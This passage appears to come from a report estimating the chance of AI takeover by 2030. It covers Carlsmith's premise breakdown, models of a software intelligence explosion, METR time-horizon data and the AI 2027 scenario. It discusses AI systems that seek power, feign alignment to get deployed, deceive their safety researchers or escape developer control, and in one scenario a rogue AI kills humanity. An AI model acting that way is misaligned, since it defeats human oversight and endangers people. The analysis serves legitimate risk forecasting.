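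In reply to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This prediction does require several unlikely events, so anyone judging it should multiply the probabilities. He thinks over-specific forecasts of how a technology will develop in the next five years can have the same weakness, though it is harder to notice. In his view, a good breakdown has as many steps as the argument needs, and includes as a separate premise any underlying cause that links several steps, such as general incompetence.

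He applies the same suspicion to his own report. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thinks such specific visions of the future are usually wrong. In addition, most of the people he discusses it with are colleagues and friends who were already worried about AI.

### Thorstad's criticism of the premises

Thorstad's estimate is very low because of the probabilities Thorstad gives to particular premises, not because of the method disputed in the debate about the multiple-stage fallacy. The lower probabilities for alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone make the estimate 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues more fully against two of Carlsmith's premises, that aligning AI is difficult and that misaligned AI will seek power. Both premises rest on the idea that power helps with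 almost any goal.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A takeover requires an AI willing to permanently disempower humanity to achieve its goals, and not every misaligned AI would be. One that valued green tea slightly too much, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous.

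Thorstad also thinks the usual examples of misaligned AI are too simple to support such a strong claim. Researchers rewarded one program for seeing few dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began hoarding keys and ignoring the chests. Modern language models understand instructions far better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

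That answer is weak evidence of what an AI would do with real tools and a real opportunity. Carlsmith had already pointed out that a misaligned system that wanted people to deploy it would have good reason to give the answers they hoped for.

Thorstad also examines theorems meant to prove that AI will seek power. In the best-known version, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals, and an AI that has been switched off has few options left. Thorstad thinks this does not show that AI would pursue power to the point of catastrophe.

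Even if he is right about most AI systems, high-impact failure requires only that some of them seek power. With many developers and millions of copies in use, a small fraction might be enough. But a few rogue systems would face many more loyal ones, which should lower the chance of disempowerment. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, another of the invited reviewers, wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to this balance of power.

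Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt that an AI would pursue its goals even if that meant disempowering humanity, but they don't justify a probability as low as 0.1% for alignment difficulty. Gaps in the argument for a premise leave its truth uncertain, and a probability that low would need positive evidence that the premise is false.

### What a breakdown can do

Two of the invited reviewers, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer, put the overall risk at 2% for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the necessary AI would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failure if the earlier premises held. The engineer put these chances at 90% and 10%. News of rapid AI progress should therefore raise Wallace's estimate a lot and the engineer's very little.

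Breaking a takeover into steps does not determine how likely each step is. When Carlsmith tried the lowest and highest values he found plausible for his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. Better estimates for 2030 require evidence about the individual steps, especially how soon very capable AI will arrive and how quickly it could then become powerful enough to take over.

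## Mathematical models of rapid AI takeoff

How quickly AI could become powerful enough to take over depends largely on recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Many forecasts of a takeover within a few years rely on this loop, because progress at an ordinary pace might not take AI from human level to far beyond it by the end of 2030. Mathematical models help show under what conditions the loop would speed up or slow down until it stops.

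In 1965, I. J. Good argued without a mathematical model that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain that it might not, because improvements get harder to find and research may run short of an input that more intelligent machines can't supply.

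Surveyed experts have mostly expected a slower takeoff than Good did. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 people conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of AI that can do most human jobs, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty years. AI researchers also gave a 10% chance when asked a similar question in the AI Impacts survey a decade later.

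### A simple model of the loop

The best-known recent model comes from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. They suppose that AI can do all AI research, while the number and quality of computer chips stay fixed. Further progress must then come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data. If that progress keeps accelerating, the result is a software intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this from slower feedback loops in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them.

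Let R be all the software research done so far, and let S be the level of software. S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research, either because each AI researcher needs half the computing power or because each does better work. The model has two equations:

S = R^r

speed of research = k × S

The constant k only sets the units of time. The exponent r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles. If r is 2, doubling R quadruples S.

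For S to double, R must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling starts from a total that is 2^(1/r) times as large, so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research. But the AI now does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. With r = 1.2 this is 0.89, so each doubling is about 11% shorter than the one before. With r = 0.7 it is 1.35, so each is about 35% longer. At exactly r = 1, every doubling takes the same time.

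The table shows how long software would take to improve if the first doubling took one month.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five doublings (32 times better) | 10 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) | 4.5 years | 10 months | 6 months |

Even with r = 0.7, the first year would bring a lot of progress. Forethought very roughly compares it to a year of current progress from software and hardware together, but starting from AI that could already do all AI research.

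With r = 1.2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into just over nine months. That cannot happen, because there is a limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips. As software approached that limit, r would fall below 1 and eventually to zero. Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to be just above human ability, since humans are presumably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. An r above 1 therefore means a burst of progress that ends at an unknown level of ability.

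The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and guessed that full automation might shorten the doubling time to a month or two. The chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Forethought expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. If the first doubling still took six months, all the times in the table would be six times as long, and a thousandfold improvement with r = 1.2 would take over three years.

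### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from historical data by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. They usually measure quality by how much less computing power a program needs to reach a fixed score on a test. If this efficiency doubles twice in the time that total research doubles once, r is 2.

Forethought relied mostly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a kind of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

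Eth and Davidson then adjusted these figures by judgement. They thought r might be up to twice as high if they counted improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps twice as high again if they counted new abilities as well as efficiency. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and researchers may have needed that growth to find better algorithms.

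*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) presents new estimates, made for Epoch AI, that use the number of published papers to measure research effort. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends Forethought's model to estimate how far and how fast software would improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, which concerns the cost of running AI rather than training it.

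| Source | Evidence | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The data are also poor. Ho and Whitfill note that counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields. The Transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by work on image recognition. If research outside the field grows more slowly than research inside it, counting both would raise r. The data also come from a period when research effort grew steadily, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it many times in a few years.

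Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Both figures assume that AI can already do all AI research, so they are not forecasts for any particular year. They estimated one important input, how far software could improve before reaching its limits, by interviewing people and asking reviewers to check the results. When a reader criticised this, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty was far wider than the model assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

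### More researchers or better ones

In the simple model, a large enough number of weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would make some number of first-year computer science students better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change very little.

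Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, so the supply of AI labour never grows.

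Tadepalli divides efficiency's growth rate of 0.92 a year by research labour's growth rate of 0.86 a year, which gives the 1.07 in the table. (These are continuous rates, so 0.86 means that labour grows about 2.4-fold each year.) The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from the plausible ranges. In 49% of the runs, both ratios were above 1, which means that an explosion happened.

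Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The result is more useful for showing which inputs to measure. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, and dividing them by 0.86 gives an r between 0.1 and 1.4.

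Even if 1.07 is correct, progress would accelerate gradually. Each doubling would take 4% less time than the last, so if the first doubling took a month, the tenth would take about 20 days. In this model, a policy that reduced the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion. The model leaves out AI that is better than any human at choosing what to research, which could speed up progress, and the computing power needed for experiments, which could slow it down.

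Cunningham and colleagues looked at whether the loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. They estimate that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since AI coding agents appeared. On these estimates, the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but they think it is getting stronger.

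### Can a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI researchers learn what works by training models and testing them, and this takes computing power. A million AI researchers might think of a million experiments but have enough chips for only a thousand. Many economists would represent this with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of research, L is the amount of research labour and K is the computing power available for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The halves mean that adding 1% to either input helps equally at the start. The number ρ (rho) depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

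ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ).

The table compares a strong bottleneck, a weak one and a case with no ceiling. The strong bottleneck has a σ of about 0.71, close to an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and the weak one has a σ of about 0.83.

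| Research labour | Speed with strong bottleneck (ρ = −0.4) | Speed with weak bottleneck (ρ = −0.2) | Speed with no ceiling (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

If the bottleneck is strong, increasing research labour from a thousand times today's level to an unlimited supply would make research only about 17% faster, even if the researchers were superintelligent.

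Research at 5.7 times today's speed would not bring 5.7 years of software progress in a year, because improvements get harder to find. If total research grows at Tadepalli's rate for research labour, a year's work at today's speed adds 0.86 times everything done so far. A year's work at 5.7 times that speed adds 4.9 times the existing total, making it 5.9 times as large. Ordinary growth would take about two years to reach that size. At the weak bottleneck's ceiling of 32, one year would bring about four years of ordinary software progress. If computing power for experiments stayed fixed, a strong bottleneck would therefore rule out the three years of progress in one year that Davidson and Houlden think likely, but a weak one might allow it.

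The evidence does not show which case is closer to the truth. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the spending of four leading AI firms between 2014 and 2024, and its two models gave opposite results from the same data. In the main model, computing power and labour replace each other easily, so there is no ceiling. The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model σ is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more chips. Which result is right depends on whether small experiments can teach researchers what they need to know about large systems.

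Even without a hard ceiling, scarce computing power can stop an explosion. Ho and Whitfill consider the case where σ is 1 and computing power makes about two-thirds of the contribution to research. AI that multiplies only labour then affects only the remaining third, so the r that matters for an explosion is a third of the usual figure. Their central estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for image recognition, both well below the threshold.

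Forethought replies that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. AI researchers could also find errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and work more on methods that need little computing power. Small experiments can be informative too. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

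The record since 2012 is another reason to doubt a strong bottleneck. The formula treats labour and computing power alike, so a shortage of researchers should limit progress as much as a shortage of chips. Computing power for AI experiments has grown far faster than the number of researchers over that period, so with a strong bottleneck, extra chips should be nearly useless by now. Yet companies still find it worthwhile to buy more. A sceptic can answer that the largest AI systems have grown as well, so the number of experiments close to full size may hardly have changed. This assumes that small experiments are poor substitutes for large ones, which is also the assumption on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

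The supply of chips will also grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that total AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, which would make it over 100 times larger after four years. More capable AI also earns money that companies can spend on chips. This growth could remove a bottleneck over several years, but it would add little computing power during a takeoff that lasted only a few months.

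Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing what they discover. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about such experiments. Because AI still can't do every part of the research, experiments over the next year or two may show diminishing returns even if AI that could do all of it would set off an intelligence explosion.

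### Harder ideas and slower growth in ability

David Thorstad, who gave an extremely low estimate when he reviewed Carlsmith's argument, also doubts that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such fast, sustained growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, some part of the process to become a bottleneck, and physical resources to run short. He also argues that huge increases in computing power have tended to bring much smaller increases in what AI can do.

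Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping up the usual pace of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. But r already accounts for this. Chip density doubled roughly 20 times over that period, while research effort doubled about four times, so r was around 5. Forethought gives 5 to 7 for computing hardware, though it says the figures may be somewhat too high. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while r stays far above 1. Progress in chips still did not explode, because people were needed to design each new generation.

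Thorstad's argument about ability is harder to answer. A doubling of S means twice as much research from the same chips, which doesn't make AI twice as intelligent. If each doubling adds a fixed amount of ability, a thousandfold improvement in S adds only about ten such steps. With r above 1, the steps would still come faster and faster, but they might add up to less than "explosion" suggests. But a few steps can be enough to matter. Chess programs improved gradually for decades and can now beat every human player. Nobody knows how many doublings separate AI that matches human researchers from AI that could overpower governments.

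### Training time and real-world data

The largest AI systems often take several months to train. If each generation needed a two-month training run, AI researchers could produce at most six generations a year, however clever they were. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut training time to a third and still train a system that was effectively ten times larger. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need no new training run. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent one.

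Data might limit what kind of AI the loop produces. An AI can test a faster algorithm on its own chips within minutes, but it can't learn chemistry or military logistics that way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. They also expect growth spurts that soon end. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, AI can at most double its speed.

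AI systems could make up for some of this by sharing experience. If a thousand copies each run one experiment, all of them can learn from the thousand results, whereas a human scientist might see only a few dozen. An AI that learned more from each example would also need less data. But the experiments would still take time and equipment.

A narrow acceleration could raise the risk of a takeover even if the economy hardly changed. Cunningham and colleagues think it might extend to tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, including mathematics and much of programming. Breaking into computer systems is largely such a task, since an attacker can quickly find out whether an attack has worked. A computer can't so easily check how well an AI manages factories or commands soldiers. A narrow acceleration might therefore produce an AI that could escape its developer's control long before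 one that could govern a country.

### What the models imply for 2030

Forethought's model begins when AI can do all AI research, so applying it to 2030 requires a separate forecast of when that will happen. Suppose it happens at the start of 2029 and the first doubling of software takes a month. With r = 1.2, software would be a thousand times better by July 2029. With r = 0.7, it would be about 180 times better by the end of 2030, although progress would be slowing throughout. If it happened in July 2030 instead, software would be about 600 times better by the end of that year with r = 1.2 and 14 times better with r = 0.7. An early start might therefore improve AI enough for a takeover even if progress slows, whereas after a late start most of the danger would come after 2030 unless r were well above 1.

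A rapid takeoff would raise each of the three probabilities that make up the chance of a takeover by 2030. AI capable of a takeover would be more likely to exist by then. Safety researchers would have only months to discover whether it had dangerous goals, and AI doing most of the research could pass such goals on to its successors. One company's AI might get so far ahead that no other AI could help stop it.

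These models do not show that an AI would seek power or succeed in taking it. Their equations contain no term for an AI's goals, and an intelligence explosion could produce systems that obey their developers. Companies or governments could also halt the research once they saw it accelerating. An AI that did seek power would have to use its advantage in software to gain control of armies, factories and energy supplies, most of which would change far more slowly than its code.

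Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that a rapid takeoff would follow by 2030. The chance of a rapid takeoff by 2030 is then 15%. If 2% of such takeoffs led to a takeover by 2030, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the probability of a takeover by that date, compared with 6 points if 40% did. This 20-fold difference comes entirely from assumptions about how AI would behave and how well people could resist it.

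## Measured AI progress and the timelines drawn from it

The models of rapid takeoff start when AI can do all AI research. Forecasters mostly estimate when that will happen by extrapolating trends in the length of tasks AI can complete in tests and in how much AI speeds up research at the companies that build it. In November 2026, a single estimate of that speed-up, made at Anthropic, led one well-known group of forecasters to conclude that AI would probably take over AI research during 2027.

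### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, an evaluation group whose findings could settle one of the key disagreements between sceptics and worriers, measures AI ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model's own working time can be different, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in ten minutes.

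METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to each AI model. They then fitted a logistic curve, which converts the human time for a task into the model's chance of success. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

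Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the value of t at which the model's chance of success is one half), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises above 50%. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and b is 1, its 80% horizon is 10 hours and its 95% horizon is about two hours. If b is 0.6, its 80% horizon is about four hours and its 95% horizon is about 18 minutes. METR saw this gap in its first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, could do some tasks that take experts hours, but it was reliable only on tasks that take them up to a few minutes.

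### A doubling every few months

METR initially estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold each year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later revision, in which the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months among recent models, or grows tenfold each year.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, had a horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had one of about 12. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her January forecast much too conservative.

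METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is close to the top of Cotra's January range, although METR has since changed the set of tasks.

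Extending the trend to the end of 2030 gives very different results depending on the doubling time. If the horizon is 40 hours now and a working year has 2,000 hours, AI would be able to complete tasks that take one person 250 years with a doubling every 3.6 months, but only 2.6 years with a doubling every seven months.

Errors in the human times matter much less for dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in those times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current pace. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

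### Weaknesses of the time-horizon tests

The older tests are nearly too easy to measure the best models. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would need.

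The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. This exaggerates the progress of models that crossed the two-to-30-minute range, but the newest models are well past it, and above 30 minutes the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI is close to the one METR assumed.

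Most of the tasks have answers a computer can check, which is a more serious problem for forecasts of automated research. Developers can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but it is much harder to train AI to choose a research direction this way. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

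### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Tests of which tasks AI can complete give only indirect evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research, so METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

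The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do. Unreleased models also affect the result. They make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that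 someone could make that argument from the public models alone.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make very important contributions to the core of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

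Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. There is little reason to doubt METR's honesty, since it took no payment from Anthropic and could say where it had relied on redacted evidence, but outside experts can't find mistakes in data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

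In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version of that report, and METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI makes progress twice as fast as any sustained earlier rate. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

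### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks from the company's own researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

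These results are far below METR's. On METR's tests, a leading model has a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a week. At OpenAI, the agents succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the gap is even larger at 80% success. Using the Epoch index, Naam estimates that METR's method would have given the best model on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizon Naam derives from OpenAI's internal data is about 12 minutes, and the one for Google is about 9 minutes, so the gaps are 133-fold and 177-fold. When Naam compares figures for the same models, rather than using the best one available, the gaps are 33-fold and 41-fold.

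Part of the gap may come from how Naam converts one measure into another. Staff may also give AI some tasks that no one could do. Anthropic could also be further ahead than either company. But Naam is probably right that extrapolations from tidy tests exaggerate what AI can do on messy research, at least for now.

It is less clear whether AI also improves more slowly at real work. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But on the logistic curve above, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the 50% horizon doubled every 4.6 months if b is 1, and every 2.8 months if b is 0.6. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is between the two. The calculation is rough, since OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they handed over, but it suggests that AI may be improving at real research about as fast as in the tests, though from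 a much lower level.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company credited its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

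All three companies may be right about themselves. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or its work may depend less on the steps that AI still does badly. But the doubling METR found applies to one company, and nobody has shown that the whole industry has sped up as much.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the best-known attempt to turn such trends into a takeover scenario. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. He is also the reviewer of Carlsmith's argument who put the probability at 65%.

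The scenario follows a fictional American company that uses each AI system to help build the next. Early in 2027 its AI automates coding, and hundreds of thousands of copies are soon doing research. China steals one of the company's models, so neither country wants to slow down. By the autumn, AI does nearly all the research, and people struggle to follow it. The company's safety researchers then find signs that its newest system is deceiving them, and someone leaks the news to the press. A small committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using the system.

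The story has two endings. In the first, the committee keeps using the suspect system, which designs a successor loyal to it. The successor wins the trust of the government and the army. It then strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two countries fill special zones with robot factories. In 2030, when people are no longer useful to it, the AI kills them with biological weapons. In the second, the committee stops using the suspect system, and researchers build successors whose reasoning they can read. People survive, but the few who control the superintelligence have enormous power.

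The first ending is an AI takeover followed by extinction within the deadline, but the authors did not forecast that this would probably happen. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for powerful AI to arrive, but their median dates were later, so they gave it less than even odds of arriving by the end of that year. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029.

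### The criticism of its timeline model

In June 2025 titotal, who also objected to Soares's list of things that must go right, published a long critique of the timeline model behind the scenario. In one part of the model, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many of them fit into

4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

This is true whatever the starting horizon, so the measurements meant to support the forecast hardly affected it. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly, and that a graph the authors had shared did not show their model's output.

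Replying for the authors, Lifland accepted several of the points and corrected the model, but he defended growth faster than exponential. He argued that an AI able to do work of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach. This is a fair reason to expect the doublings to speed up at some point, but not to expect that before 2030. The critique therefore casts more doubt on the model's precision than on the possibility of an early date.

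In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

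The 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the mistaken graph that titotal had criticized. Whether the prediction looks good or poor therefore depends on which of the two is used as the baseline.

At the 65% pace alone, the scenario's takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. When they made that estimate, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. More data raised the estimated pace to about 75% by July 2026, and to between 70% and 90% by August.

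### The AI Futures Model

The group's newer AI Futures Model simulates how computing power and software improve, and how automation then speeds up research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used time horizons to estimate how much progress this would take. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

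In August 2026 they added two alternatives, one of which extends company revenue and the other uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They prefer uplift, and their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate:

months to go = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the uplift today, U is the uplift of an Automated Coder and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and D = 5, which give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

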